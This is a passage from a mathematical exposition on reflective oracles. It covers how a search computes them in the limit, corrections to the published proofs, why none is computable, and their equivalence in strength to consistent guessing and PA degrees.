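Suppose the search tries smaller values first. It begins with 0 at levels 1 to 4, since every value passes at these levels. At level 5, an extension of 0 can only be 0 or 1/32, and both fail. The search goes back to level 4 and tries 1/16, which can lead to at most 3/32 at level 5. These values fail too, so it goes back further. To reach 15/32 at level 5, an entry must be at least 7/16 at level 4, which requires at least 3/8 at level 3 and at least 1/4 at level 2. The entry can still be 0 at level 1, because it can rise from 0 to 1/4 at level 2.

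| Level | Values that pass | First attempt | Final chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | all multiples of 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | all multiples of 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 4 | all multiples of 1/16 | 0 | 7/16 |
| 5 | 15/32, 1/2, 17/32 | stuck | 15/32 |
| 6 | 31/64, 1/2, 33/64 | | 31/64 |

The search never backtracks after level 5. The entry at level k is 1/2 − 2^−k, so the guesses approach 1/2 without reaching it. Each guess is 2^−k from this limit, the largest distance the extension rule allows, so a margin of 2^−k is just large enough.

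The search order does not affect the limit here, because every reflective oracle answers this query with probability 1/2. It does affect the limit for the machine H, which makes the corresponding query about itself and outputs the answer unchanged. If H also takes five steps, 0, 1, 1/2 and the neighbours of 1/2 all pass at every level. A search that tries small values first keeps the entry at 0 forever, and one that tries large values first keeps it at 1. Both limits are valid, so the program's arbitrary search order determines which reflective oracle it computes.

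### The safety margin and the starting tables

The 2016 proof has a small error in its margin. Leike and colleagues subtract 2^−(k+1) from the probability of each answer, half as much as in the rules above, and Leike's thesis uses the same margin. This is too little to guarantee that simulated probabilities never fall from one level to the next. Suppose an entry is 1/2 at level 1 and falls to 1/4 at level 2, which the extension rule allows. With the smaller margin, the probability of receiving a 1 is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 at level 1 but only 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 at level 2. The inequality in the 2016 proof is correct for a margin of 2^−k, which Wyeth and colleagues use.

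The larger margin also covers a second gap in the 2016 proof, which assumes that each table in the chain is within 2^−(k+1) of the limit, as a rounded table would be. The extension rule guarantees only that it is within 2^−k, and an entry can be that far off at every level, as in the liar machine's chain.

The theorem still holds with the smaller margin, though the last step of the proof changes slightly. Rounded versions of a reflective oracle still pass the test, since their entries are within 2^−(k+1) of the original. In the limit, the simulated probabilities only have to exceed p eventually whenever the true probability does; they don't have to rise steadily or stay below the true ones. The argument about runs of at most s steps guarantees this for any margin that shrinks to zero.

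The search can begin from three 1-partial oracles, although both papers say there are exactly two. Their definition allows the single entry to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and when the oracle answers about several symbols, there are three choices for each. The miscount doesn't affect the proof, which needs only a finite number of starting points, but it could mislead someone writing the program. With the 2016 margin, the liar machine's entry must be exactly 1/2 from level 5 on, and only a chain that starts at 1/2 can satisfy this, so a search that began only from 0 and 1 would run out of partial oracles.

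### A single cutoff and larger alphabets

The search described so far yields an oracle that meets the 2016 conditions, which allow erratic answers inside the gap left by non-halting. Wyeth and colleagues adapted the search to produce a step reflective oracle and to handle machines whose outputs come from any finite alphabet. For each symbol a, their oracle answers whether T outputs a with probability above p.

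The 2015 existence theorem covers only outputs of 0 and 1, so the existence of reflective oracles for larger alphabets had to be proved first. That proof also uses Kakutani's theorem, but it assigns each machine a full probability distribution over the alphabet instead of a single number, so the cutoffs for the different symbols automatically add up to one.

The search has to enforce this in finite tables. Take a machine that never halts, with possible outputs a, b and c. The simulated probabilities are all zero, so the two reflection conditions place no limits on the entries. A table could answer 1 at the threshold 0.5 for all three symbols, as though each had a probability above one half. It could also answer 0 at the threshold 0.3 and 1 at 0.6 for the same symbol. The new version of the test rejects both tables by adding requirements for each machine and input:

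- For each symbol, the entries must not increase as the threshold p rises.
- For each symbol, at most one threshold may have an entry strictly between 0 and 1.
- If we take the largest threshold with the entry 1 for each symbol, these thresholds must add up to at most one.
- If we take the smallest threshold with the entry 0 for each symbol, these must add up to at least one.

If a symbol has no entry of 1, its largest threshold with the entry 1 counts as 0. If it has no entry of 0, its smallest threshold with the entry 0 counts as 1. These checks are all finite, and a rounded step reflective oracle passes them. If q is the oracle's cutoff for a symbol, every threshold with the entry 1 is at most q, and every threshold with the entry 0 is at least q. Since the cutoffs add up to one, the largest thresholds with the entry 1 sum to at most one, and the smallest thresholds with the entry 0 sum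 to at least one.

In the limit, these requirements produce a single cutoff for each symbol. An entry strictly between 0 and 1 at level k is at least 2^−k from both 0 and 1. Its changes over any finite number of later levels total less than that, so it never reaches 0 or 1 at any finite level. The exceptional threshold for a symbol, if there is one, therefore stays the same once it has appeared. Every other threshold has an entry of 0 or 1, and the thresholds with a 1 are all below those with a 0. As the list of queries includes more rational thresholds, the largest threshold with a 1 and the smallest with a 0 converge to the same number, the cutoff. At every level, the largest thresholds with a 1 for each symbol add up to at most one, and the smallest with a 0 add up to at least one, so the cutoffs add up to exactly one.

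Wyeth and colleagues conclude that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for every finite alphabet. The two-symbol case gives the step reflective oracle that Kusum uses for prediction.

The same table can extend several different tables, so the possible chains form a network whose branches can rejoin, rather than a tree. A program can save work by remembering which tables it has already ruled out. In the liar example, a search that tries small values first and keeps no such record rejects values 40 times at level 5 before it accepts 15/32, although those rejections involve only 15 different values.

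### What is constructive and what is not

Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, in contrast to the 2015 existence proof, which was nonconstructive and used the axiom of choice. The search itself is constructive, because it is an explicit program and every test it performs is finite. But the proof that the search never runs out of tables relies on the 2015 theorem for its infinite chain. Without that theorem, we would have no guarantee that there is a reflective oracle to find.

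The forum post *a limit computable self reflective distribution*, on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, uses the same two steps to construct a probability distribution over the sentences of a logical theory, one that is right about its own probabilities. Kakutani's theorem shows that such a distribution exists. A procedure with a halting oracle then goes through the sentences that might describe such a distribution and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. Like the search for a reflective oracle, this procedure relies on a separate proof that a solution exists.

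The infinite-dimensional theorem is not needed to prove that reflective oracles with outputs 0 and 1 exist. Fallenstein and colleagues also gave an elementary existence proof for finite sets of queries, provided that the machines always halt, make a limited number of queries, and query only within the set. They turned each such set into a game with finitely many players, in which any Nash equilibrium gives the answers of an oracle reflective on that set. Combining this result with the search gives a new proof that reflective oracles exist, which neither they nor Leike and colleagues spell out.

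For each level k, we alter the machines in the first k queries. Each altered machine runs its original for k steps and outputs 0 if the original has produced no bit by then or has made a query beyond the first k. When the original makes one of the first k queries, the altered machine makes the corresponding query about altered machines. The new queries form a finite set of the required kind, so some Nash equilibrium gives reflective answers to them. We round these answers to the grids of levels 1 to k. With any of the rounded tables, the simulation of an original machine is no more likely than the altered machine to output 1, and no more likely to output 0. By the same argument as before, the rounded tables pass the test, and they form a chain that reaches level k.

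This works for every k, so there are passing chains of every finite length. Since each table has finitely many extensions, König's lemma implies that there is also an infinite passing chain. Its limit is a reflective oracle.

The non-constructive step in this version of the proof is König's lemma, which guarantees that at least one starting table has an infinite chain above it but does not identify which one. If a program could always identify such a table, and then a suitable extension at each later level, it could build the oracle without backtracking. Its table at level k would be final, with every entry within 2^−k of the limit, so the oracle would be estimable.

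## Why no reflective oracle is computable, and which ones solve the halting problem

The search for a reflective oracle keeps revising its answers and never signals that they are final. No program can estimate any reflective oracle's answer probabilities to whatever precision we request. Leike and colleagues mention this in a single sentence, saying that an argument like their proof about the halting problem would also show it. We give this simpler proof first because the one about halting builds on it.

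### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose that O is a reflective oracle whose answer probabilities are estimable. An ordinary program can then compute, for any query, a rational number r within 1/3 of the probability that O answers 1. Let C be the machine that works as follows:

1. It writes down the query (C, ε, 1/2), which it can do because a program can contain its own description.
2. It computes an estimate r of O(C, ε, 1/2) to within 1/3.
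3. It outputs 0 if r is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

C flips no coins, makes no oracle calls and always halts, so it outputs the same bit on every run. If that bit is 1, then λ(1|ε) = 1, which is above 1/2, and O must answer 1 with certainty. But then r is above 2/3, so C outputs 0. If the bit is 0, then λ(0|ε) = 1, and O must answer 0 with certainty. But then r is below 1/3, so C outputs 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so O's answer probabilities are not estimable.

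Any error below 1/2 would work as well as 1/3, because the estimate only has to distinguish an answer probability of 0 from one of 1.

The proof needs C to halt, so it does not rule out limit-computable oracles. If we only have a sequence of guesses that converges to O, C could use the k-th guess for some fixed k. That guess would be wrong about C, but later guesses could be right. C could not wait until the guesses had settled, because it could not compute when that happens.

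The proof also needs C to be deterministic. The liar machine L outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer too, but that answer is a random bit, so the oracle can avoid a contradiction by flipping a fair coin. C uses the oracle's probability instead of a random bit. Even if O(C, ε, 1/2) were exactly 1/2, C would compute the same r and output the same bit on every run, so the oracle would not be allowed to randomize.

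Sampling the oracle would not be enough for C to contradict it. Suppose C called the oracle 1,001 times on its own query and output the opposite of the majority answer. The oracle could answer each call with a fair coin flip. The majority would then be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so would C's output.

Having C first estimate the oracle's answer probability fails in the same way. Let N be a machine that makes some query (T, x, p) and outputs the answer. N always halts, and it outputs 1 with probability exactly O(T, x, p), so a machine with access to O can use binary search on N to estimate this probability to any precision with no risk of error. But different runs may give different estimates. If C uses this method on its own query, the first threshold is 1/2, which is also the probability, so the oracle may answer at random. C is then equally likely to place the probability in the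 lower or upper half of the interval, so its output is again a fair coin flip.

### Coin flips do not help

Reflective oracles answer at random, but even an ordinary program that flips coins cannot imitate one exactly. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program S has no oracle but, on every query (T, x, p), outputs 1 with probability O(T, x, p) and 0 otherwise, just as O does.

To get a contradiction, C has to compute the probability that S outputs 1. Running S on C's own query and outputting the opposite is not enough, because that is the liar machine with S in place of the oracle, and a fair coin flip satisfies both.

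It can do this by running S on every possible sequence of coin flips, since the output probabilities of an ordinary machine that halts with probability one are estimable. C sets r to an estimate within 1/3 of the true probability, and the contradiction follows as before. An ordinary randomized program can therefore imitate an oracle exactly only if the oracle is estimable. Since no reflective oracle is estimable, no such program can imitate one exactly.

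### The corollary about halting

Leike and colleagues also state a corollary that no single machine can turn every reflective oracle into a halting oracle. As printed, the corollary is that there is no probabilistic machine T such that, for every program e and every reflective oracle, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if e halts and below 1/2 if it does not.

The statement is false as printed. Let W be the machine that runs e and outputs 1 if e halts. W outputs 1 with probability one if e halts and probability zero if it doesn't, so it meets the condition without calling the oracle. But W doesn't decide halting, because it outputs nothing when e runs forever. Leike's thesis repeats the printed condition.

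For programs that do not halt, the proof needs the stronger condition that T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0 to the query (T, e, 1/2). If T merely fails to output 1, the threshold 1/2 may lie in the gap left by T's chance of not halting, where any answer is legal. For W and a program that runs forever, this gap is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Requiring T to halt with probability one would also repair the statement, since T would then output 0 whenever it did not output 1.

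With the stronger condition, the proof works. Suppose T exists, and let O be the limit-computable reflective oracle that the search produces. O always answers the query (T, e, 1/2) with 1 if e halts and 0 if it doesn't, even if T is right only slightly more than half the time. Every machine with access to O can therefore reliably decide whether e halts.

By the limit lemma for real-valued functions, a program with a halting oracle can estimate any limit-computable function. So C can estimate O(C, ε, 1/2) to within 1/3, using queries about T whenever it needs to know whether a program halts. The reflection conditions determine the answer to every query, so C is still deterministic and still always halts, and doing the opposite leads to the same contradiction.

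The proof gives a single oracle with which every machine fails. This is stronger than the corollary, which requires only that each machine fail with some oracle, possibly a different one each time. A comment on the forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* makes the same point about a proof for a related kind of oracle. That kind reports a program's yes-or-no output if there is one and may answer either way if there isn't.

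That related result also casts doubt on Leike and colleagues' explanation for the corollary. They think randomness removes the information needed to decide halting. But the oracles in the forum post never answer at random, and the post proves that no single machine can turn all of them into halting oracles either. The two kinds of oracle share the freedom to give any answer about programs that produce no output. Randomness also isn't enough to prevent an oracle from deciding halting, because some reflective oracles decide it.

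### Oracles that do decide halting

Fallenstein and colleagues write that the oracles they consider are not halting oracles. The definition does not require them to be, but an oracle can meet the definition and also contain extra information.

Let Z be a machine that loops forever on every input. The reflection conditions don't constrain the oracle's answers to queries about Z, so we can choose them. For every threshold p, let the oracle answer (Z, e, p) with 1 if program e halts and 0 if e runs forever. A machine can then find out whether e halts by making the single query (Z, e, 1/2).

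Wyeth and colleagues showed that we can extend these answers to a full reflective oracle. The extended oracle must also be right about other machines that use the answers about Z, and a general theorem by Fallenstein and colleagues ensures this. For any set R of queries and any oracle O′, reflective or not, some oracle meets the reflection conditions on R and agrees with O′ on all other queries. The proof is their fixed-point argument, except that the answers outside R stay at the values O′ gives them. Kakutani's theorem still applies when these answers are held constant, so a fixed point still exists.

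The theorem can be used to extend a set of chosen answers to a reflective oracle. Let A be a set of machines that query the oracle only about machines in A, and let O′ be correct about all of them. If R is the set of all queries about machines outside A, the theorem gives an oracle that is reflective on R and agrees with O′ about A. The machines in A get the same answers from both oracles, so they behave the same way, and the answers about them remain correct. The new oracle is therefore reflective on every query. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis. For the halting problem, A contains only Z, which makes no queries.

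Non-halting machines are convenient here but not essential. We can instead use an infinite list of coordination games, one for each program. In game e, two players each choose 0 or 1, and both win a dollar if they match. Each player is a machine that queries the oracle about whether the other will choose 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the answer. Both choosing 1 is a Nash equilibrium of every game, and so is both choosing 0. We can therefore fix the oracle's answers so that the players choose 1 in game e if program e halts and 0 if it doesn't. These answers are correct, and the two machines query only about each other, so the same method gives a full reflective oracle. The players' choices then show which programs halt, even though the players themselves are machines that always halt.

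### What the extra information costs

No reflective oracle that decides halting is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because every probability measure on infinite sequences is computable with a suitable reflective oracle. They don't single out the oracles that decide halting, but the result follows from the proof of the corrected corollary, which derives a contradiction using only that O is limit-computable and that a machine with access to O can decide halting.

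A reflective oracle cannot simply store the halting problem next to its other answers, even though the halting problem and some reflective oracles are both limit-computable. Every machine that queries the oracle can use the stored answers, and the oracle must predict those machines as well. A machine with access to O can run any program written for a machine with a halting oracle by sending each of the program's halting questions to O as a query about Z. So O must correctly answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle, and a list of which ordinary programs halt does not contain those answers.

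Let X be any yes-or-no problem that some machine can decide, with probability above 1/2 on each input, using a reflective oracle O. The same reasoning shows that no program can estimate O from the answers to X. If one could, C would obtain the answers to X from O, estimate O(C, ε, 1/2), and do the opposite. Taking X to be a computable problem shows that O is not estimable. If a machine can decide the halting problem in this way using O, then O is also not limit-computable.

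One further limit is enough to compute some reflective oracle that solves the halting problem. A program with a halting oracle can compute one in the limit, although it cannot estimate any of them. The program runs the search for a reflective oracle with an added test that rejects any table whose entries about Z differ from the chosen 0s and 1s. Some reflective oracle gives the chosen answers, and its rounded versions form an infinite chain of tables that pass, so the search settles for the same reasons as before.

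We can repeat the construction with any problem in place of the halting problem, including the halting problem for programs that have a halting oracle. To show that there is no strongest reflective oracle, we can take any reflective oracle O, write one of its names as an infinite sequence of bits, and encode that sequence in the answers that a second reflective oracle gives about Z. A machine with the second oracle can then estimate O to any precision, but by the general rule, no program can estimate the second oracle from that name of O.

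### Three questions about strength

The reflection conditions allow oracles of very different power, so there is no single answer to how strong a reflective oracle is. Kusum is careful to say only that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

No reflective oracle is estimable, but some, such as the limit-computable ones, are too weak to decide halting. According to another comment on the forum post, some are also low, meaning that the halting problem for machines that use them is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

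What a machine can compute with a reflective oracle depends on which oracle it uses. For any probability measure on infinite sequences, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it. But no single oracle works for all measures, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, because there are uncountably many measures and only countably many machines.

Wyeth and colleagues showed that every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle, and they ask whether any other measure is. Any yes-or-no problem that every reflective oracle can decide must be limit-computable, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. If a machine T decides a problem with such an oracle, the oracle's answer to (T, x, 1/2) is the correct answer for x, and successive guesses at the oracle's answers converge to it. Not every reflective oracle can decide the halting problem, however.

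## The exact strength: consistent guessing

Reflective oracles differ widely in power, but the power needed to compute at least one of them is exactly the power needed to solve a problem called consistent guessing. No program can solve this problem, but it is strictly easier than the halting problem.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem in a blog post, *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011). We are given an ordinary program M, with no oracle and no coin flips, that either outputs a bit or runs forever. If M outputs a bit, we must name that bit. If M runs forever, we may name either bit, but we must still answer. A consistent guesser is a table of such answers, one for every program. There are many consistent guessers, because either answer is allowed for a program that runs forever.

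No program P computes a consistent guesser, because another program Q could run P on Q's own description and output the opposite of P's guess. With a halting oracle, we can solve the problem by asking whether M halts, running it if it does, and answering 0 if it doesn't.

### Why guessing is easier than halting

In the comments under the post, Aaronson asked whether a consistent guesser would be enough to solve the halting problem. If not, consistent guessing would be the first natural problem Aaronson had seen that is harder than every computable problem but easier than halting. Andrew Drucker replied with a proof that it is not enough, found a gap in it, and later wrote up a complete proof. This proof shows more generally that for any uncomputable yes-or-no problem, there is a consistent guesser that no machine can use to decide it. Drucker presented this as an exposition of a known theorem,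 which another commenter traced to a 1972 paper by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare.

Jessica Taylor found Drucker's write-up hard to follow and gave a different proof in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* in 2024. Suppose a machine R could solve the halting problem with any consistent guesser. Given a machine N that uses a halting oracle, we can replace each of its halting questions with a run of R to get a machine N′ that uses a guesser instead. N′ halts with every consistent guesser if N halts, and with none if N doesn't. Taylor showed that "N′ halts with every consistent guesser" is a Σ1 statement, so a halting oracle can tell whether it is true. A machine with a halting oracle could then solve the halting problem for all such machines, which is impossible for the same reason that no ordinary program solves the ordinary halting problem.

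To show that the statement is Σ1, Taylor described the run of N′ in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false variables using words such as "and", "not" and "if". For each program M, one variable represents the claim that the guesser answers 1 about M. For each possible state of N′, another represents the claim that N′ reaches that state. A last variable, H, represents the claim that N′ halts. The axioms are as follows:

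- If M in fact outputs 1, the guesser answers 1 about M. If M in fact outputs 0, the guesser answers 0.
- N′ reaches its starting state.
- If N′ reaches a state, it also reaches the next one. Where the step is a query, the next state depends on the guesser's answer.
- If N′ reaches a state in which it halts, then H.

A program can list these axioms, adding the one about M's output if and when M halts. If N′ halts with every guesser, then H is true whenever all the axioms are, so H has a proof by the completeness theorem for propositional logic. If N′ runs forever with some guesser, that guesser's answers and the states N′ reaches make every axiom true and H false, so H has no proof. N′ therefore halts with every guesser exactly when H has a proof, and a program can search for one.

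The argument depends on compactness. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. If N′ halts with every guesser, finitely many facts about which programs have halted are enough to prove that it does.

The same method also allows a shorter ending. The statement "R outputs 'never halts' for program e with every guesser" is Σ1 too, so if R existed, a program could list all the programs that never halt and thereby solve the halting problem. The same argument shows that any yes-or-no problem is computable if a single machine decides it with every consistent guesser.

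### PA degrees

Logicians had studied consistent guessing long before it had that name. Two oracles have the same Turing degree if each can be computed from the other. A PA degree is one that can compute a completion of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A completion is a consistent theory that includes those axioms and, for every sentence of arithmetic, contains either the sentence or its negation. The PA degrees are exactly the degrees that solve consistent guessing.

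We can turn a completion of PA into a guesser by looking up the sentence "M outputs 1" and answering 1 if the completion contains it and 0 if it doesn't. If M outputs 1, PA proves the sentence, and if M outputs 0, PA proves its negation, so the answer is right in both cases. Aaronson used this step to prove Rosser's theorem, which implies that no program computes a completion of PA. Kleene's 1967 textbook has much the same argument.

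To get a completion from a guesser, we go through the sentences one at a time, adding either the sentence or its negation to the theory so far. For a sentence A, we write a program that searches for a contradiction in the theory with A added and, in parallel, in the theory with "not A" added. It outputs 0 if A leads to a contradiction first and 1 if "not A" does. We run the guesser on this program and add A if the guess is 1 and "not A" if it is 0. If only one choice leads to a contradiction, the guess must match the program's output, so we add the other choice. If neither does, either choice is safe. They can't both lead to a contradiction, because the theory so far is consistent.

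Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment under Taylor's post that the standard axioms of set theory would define the same degrees as arithmetic does.

### Paths through a tree

The trick of asking which option fails first also finds infinite paths through trees. A tree here is a set of finite bit strings that a program can recognize and that contains every beginning of each member. Each string branches into the strings in the set that extend it by one bit. The infinite sequences whose beginnings all lie in the tree form a Π1 class. *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone et al., 2010) surveys what is known about such classes. A program can recognize a sequence outside the class after finitely many bits, but it may never be able to confirm that a sequence is inside.

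The consistent guessers form a Π1 class, because we can run all programs in parallel and reject a table of answers as soon as some program outputs a bit that contradicts it.

With a guesser, we can find a path through any infinite tree of this kind. At each string, we write a program that explores the two branches above it and outputs 1 if the 0 branch turns out to be finite first, and 0 if the 1 branch does. The guesser's answer is the next bit of the path. If exactly one branch is finite, the guess avoids it, so the string always has infinitely many extensions. Consistent guessing is itself a problem of this kind, and a solution to it solves all the others, so it is the hardest of them.

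### The low basis theorem

Every nonempty Π1 class has a low member, by the low basis theorem that Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972. A member is low if the halting problem for machines that use it as an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

In Diamondstone and colleagues' proof, a program with a halting oracle goes through all the machines that could use the path as an oracle and settles, before the path is known, whether each will halt. For the first machine, it forms a smaller tree by keeping only the strings on which the machine has not halted after as many steps as the string has bits. The program can use the halting oracle to determine whether this tree is infinite, because a search for a level with no strings halts exactly when the tree is finite.

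If the smaller tree is infinite, the program keeps it, and the machine runs forever on every remaining path. If the smaller tree is finite, the program keeps the original tree, and the machine halts on every path. The program then repeats this for the next machine, starting from the tree it kept.

Each tree is infinite, so by compactness at least one path lies in all of them. Maia (2023) notes in *A Proof of the Low Basis Theorem* that there is only one such path, because some of the machines test a single bit of the path, and settling whether they halt fixes that bit. The program uses only an ordinary halting oracle to determine which machines halt when they use this path, so the path is low.

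Some consistent guesser is therefore low, and no machine can use it to solve the halting problem. If one could, machines with this guesser could compute everything that machines with a halting oracle can. Their halting problem would then be harder than the ordinary one, so the guesser would not be low.

### From a reflective oracle to a guesser and back

Computing some reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing. We derive both directions here.

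Suppose first that we have a name of a reflective oracle O. To guess the output of a program M, we look up an estimate of O(M, ε, 1/2) to within 1/4, and answer 1 if it is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If M outputs 1, then O answers 1 with certainty, so the estimate is at least 3/4. If M outputs 0, the estimate is at most 1/4. If M runs forever, the estimate can be anything, but it is a fixed rational number, so we get a definite answer.

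In the other direction, a guesser lets us search the tables for a reflective oracle without backtracking. Some of the three starting tables may be dead ends, with no infinite chain of passing tables above them, but at least one is not. For any two tables A and B, we write a program that explores the passing chains above both, one level at a time. It outputs 1 if A's chains run out first and 0 if B's do, with ties going to 1. We run the guesser on this program and discard A if the guess is 1 and B if it is 0. If exactly one table is a dead end, we discard that one. Two such comparisons leave a single starting table with an infinite chain above it.

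We then compare that table's extensions in the same way. If its entry is 1/2, it has 15 extensions, because the old entry can take three values and the new one five. Picking one takes 14 comparisons. Repeating this at every level gives an infinite chain of tables whose limit is a reflective oracle. No table is ever replaced, so each entry at level k is within 2^−k of the limit, and the tables therefore make up a name of the oracle. The same procedure produces a step reflective oracle if we use the stricter test.

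The guesser guarantees that we never discard a good table in favour of a dead end, which is enough for the walk. Unlike a halting oracle, it can't determine whether a given table is a dead end, and if both tables are dead ends or neither is, we learn nothing from its answer.

### What this implies about reflective oracles

The names of reflective oracles form a Π1 class, provided we round each entry at precision k to a multiple of 2^−k so that it has finitely many possible values. A program that reads a name can detect any violation of the reflection conditions. If λ(1|x) is above p but the oracle answers 1 with probability less than one, the program can confirm both facts from good enough approximations. The same holds for the condition on 0. The program can also detect entries that are too far apart to describe the same probability.

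By the low basis theorem, some reflective oracle has a low name, as Eisenstat also noted under Taylor's post. This strengthens the theorem that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, since every low oracle is limit-computable but not every limit-computable oracle is low. Diamondstone and colleagues give a sharper version of the low basis theorem. It yields a name for which an ordinary program can guess whether the e-th machine halts when using that name, revising its guess at most 2^(e+1) times.

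Compactness also lets a program list certain facts that hold for all reflective oracles. Suppose that machine T, on input x, outputs 1 with probability above p with every reflective oracle. A program can confirm this by computing the simulated probability λ_k(1|x) for every passing chain that reaches level k, and stopping at the first level where all these probabilities exceed p. Simulated probabilities never exceed the true ones, and every reflective oracle is the limit of a passing chain, so the program stops only if the claim is true.

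If the program never stopped, every level would have a chain with a simulated probability of at most p. Simulated probabilities never fall along a chain, so these chains would form an infinite tree. An infinite path through the tree would give a reflective oracle under which T outputs 1 with probability at most p, contrary to the assumption.

This gives another proof that no single machine decides halting with every reflective oracle. Such a machine, with any reflective oracle, would output 0 with probability above 1/2 for every program that never halts. The same method, with 0 in place of 1, would then list all the programs that never halt, which no program can do.

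We can also answer Wyeth and colleagues' question about measures. Only estimable measures are computable with every reflective oracle. The proof, derived here, uses two oracles. The first is a limit-computable reflective oracle, and any measure μ computable with it is itself limit-computable. The second comes from a second theorem of Jockusch and Soare, which Diamondstone and colleagues describe. Every nonempty Π1 class has a computably dominated member, meaning that every function from whole numbers to whole numbers computable from that member stays below some computable function. We take a reflective oracle with a computably dominated name and suppose that μ is also computable with it.

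A machine given that name can estimate μ, so for each m it can find a stage, no earlier than m, at which the limit procedure's guesses for the first m strings are all within 2^−m of the true values. The machine computes this stage from m, so the stage is below b(m) for some computable function b.

An ordinary program can now narrow down the values of μ. For each m, it keeps only the assignments of probabilities that, at some stage from m to b(m), are within 2^−m of the guesses on all of the first m strings. Only μ meets this condition for every m, because the guesses converge to μ. By compactness, finitely many values of m are enough to confine the probability of any given string to an interval as short as we like, so the program can compute μ to any precision, which makes μ estimable.

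### The part played by randomness

A machine can build a consistent guesser by calling a reflective oracle, even though the calls return random bits rather than a name. For each program M in order, it makes the query (M, ε, 1/2) once and stores the answer. If M outputs a bit, the oracle's answer is always correct. If M runs forever, the answer may be random, but storing it makes it permanent. The stored table is a consistent guesser with probability one, though another run may produce a different table.

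The method also works for programs that can consult a problem X, as long as some machine can decide X using the oracle. The stored answers then form a consistent guesser for those programs. Computability theorists call such a guesser PA relative to X. *PA Relative to an Enumeration Oracle* (Goh, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the ability to compute a member of every nonempty Π1 class whose tree is computable with X.

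Coin flips alone can't replace the oracle. A table filled in by coin flips is right about any n halting programs with probability 2^−n, so its probability of being right about all of them is zero. Jockusch and Soare proved more generally that every randomized program has probability zero of producing a consistent guesser.

To see why, suppose a program S succeeded with positive probability. After some finite sequence of coin flips, its probability of success would be above 3/4. We fix those flips and calculate, ever more accurately, how likely S is to answer 0 or 1 about a program M. We give whichever answer is first shown to have probability above 1/4. If M halts, S gives the right answer with probability above 3/4 and the wrong one with probability below 1/4, so we give the right one. If M runs forever, S still has to answer with probability above 3/4, so at least one answer has probability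 above 3/8. The procedure therefore always stops, so it computes a consistent guesser without randomness, which is impossible.

The oracle can guess consistently, then, because it is right about every program that halts. Randomness lets it also be right about machines that call it, a requirement that a deterministic guesser does not have to meet.

### No fixed name

A machine with a reflective oracle O can print a name of O by using binary search to estimate each answer probability, but different runs may print different names. No machine can print the same name every time. If a machine P did, then C, the machine that does the opposite of what its oracle predicts, could use P to get the same estimate of O(C, ε, 1/2) on every run. C would then always output the same bit, and O could not predict it correctly.

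P has probability zero of printing any particular name R. If the probability were positive, there would be some finite sequence of coin flips and oracle answers after which P would print R with probability above 1/2. We could build that sequence into a new machine P′, which would then continue with fresh flips and calls. P′ would get each digit of R right with probability above 1/2, so querying O about P′ at the threshold 1/2 would give each digit with certainty. A machine that made these queries would print R on every run, which we have just ruled out.

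No reflective oracle therefore has an easiest name, meaning one computable from each of its other names. If R were such a name, then for every name the machine printed, some program would convert it into R. There are only countably many programs, so a single program, run on the machine's output, would print R with positive probability.

### Neutral measures

Leonid Levin's neutral measures, from the theory of randomness, follow the same pattern. A randomness test detects regularities that are very unlikely under a given probability measure. If the measure describes a fair coin, the all-zeros sequence fails, because the probability of starting with n zeros is 2^−n. Under a neutral measure, every infinite sequence counts as random, including the all-zeros sequence.

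A program that can read the measure can construct a sequence that fails. It repeatedly extends a string by two bits, each time choosing an extension that has low probability. Day and Miller (2013), in *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures*, explain why a neutral measure can exist anyway. The program has to read the measure from a name, and a different name may lead it to a different sequence. A sequence counts as non-random only if it fails with every name, and under a neutral measure no sequence does. The machine C fails to contradict a reflective oracle for much the same reason.

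Day and Miller proved that neutral measures exist using Kakutani's theorem, and they remark that every known proof uses a fixed-point theorem or something equivalent. Once we know that neutral measures exist, they are relatively easy to find, because some nonempty Π1 class consists entirely of their names, so every PA degree computes such a name. Conversely, every name of a neutral measure computes a consistent guesser. No neutral measure has a name of least Turing degree.

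One of the theorems they use, an earlier result of Miller's, also applies to reflective oracles. It implies that if an infinite list of real numbers between 0 and 1 has no easiest name, then all its names compute the same consistent guesser. The answer probabilities of a reflective oracle O are such a list, so all names of O compute the same guesser G. A machine that calls O can therefore print G with positive probability, by printing a name of O and converting it to G. By the argument about P′, a machine can then print G on every run, whereas the table of stored answers may change from run to run.

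This means there is no weakest reflective oracle. From G, we can compute a name of some reflective oracle O′ by walking through the tables. But a machine using O can decide every answer in G, so no program can estimate O from G, and therefore none can estimate O from that name of O′. So O′ is strictly weaker than O, and repeating the construction gives an infinite sequence of oracles, each strictly weaker than the one before.

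## How computable are the predictors and agents built on the oracle?

If a reflective oracle O is limit-computable, the ideal predictors and agents built on it are also limit-computable, although some of their counterparts in ordinary computation are not.

### Completed and raw probabilities

Wyeth and colleagues use the binary search described earlier to estimate completed probabilities with O. These probabilities are also limit-computable, because a program can run the same search with a halting oracle in place of O. Since O is limit-computable, the program can estimate O's answer probabilities. At each threshold p, it estimates O(T, x, p) to within 1/3, then moves up if the estimate is above 1/2 and down otherwise. Each move keeps the cutoff q in the interval, so the program can estimate q to any precision, and q is therefore limit-computable by the limit lemma. Under the 2016 definition,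 the program instead averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its estimated probability.

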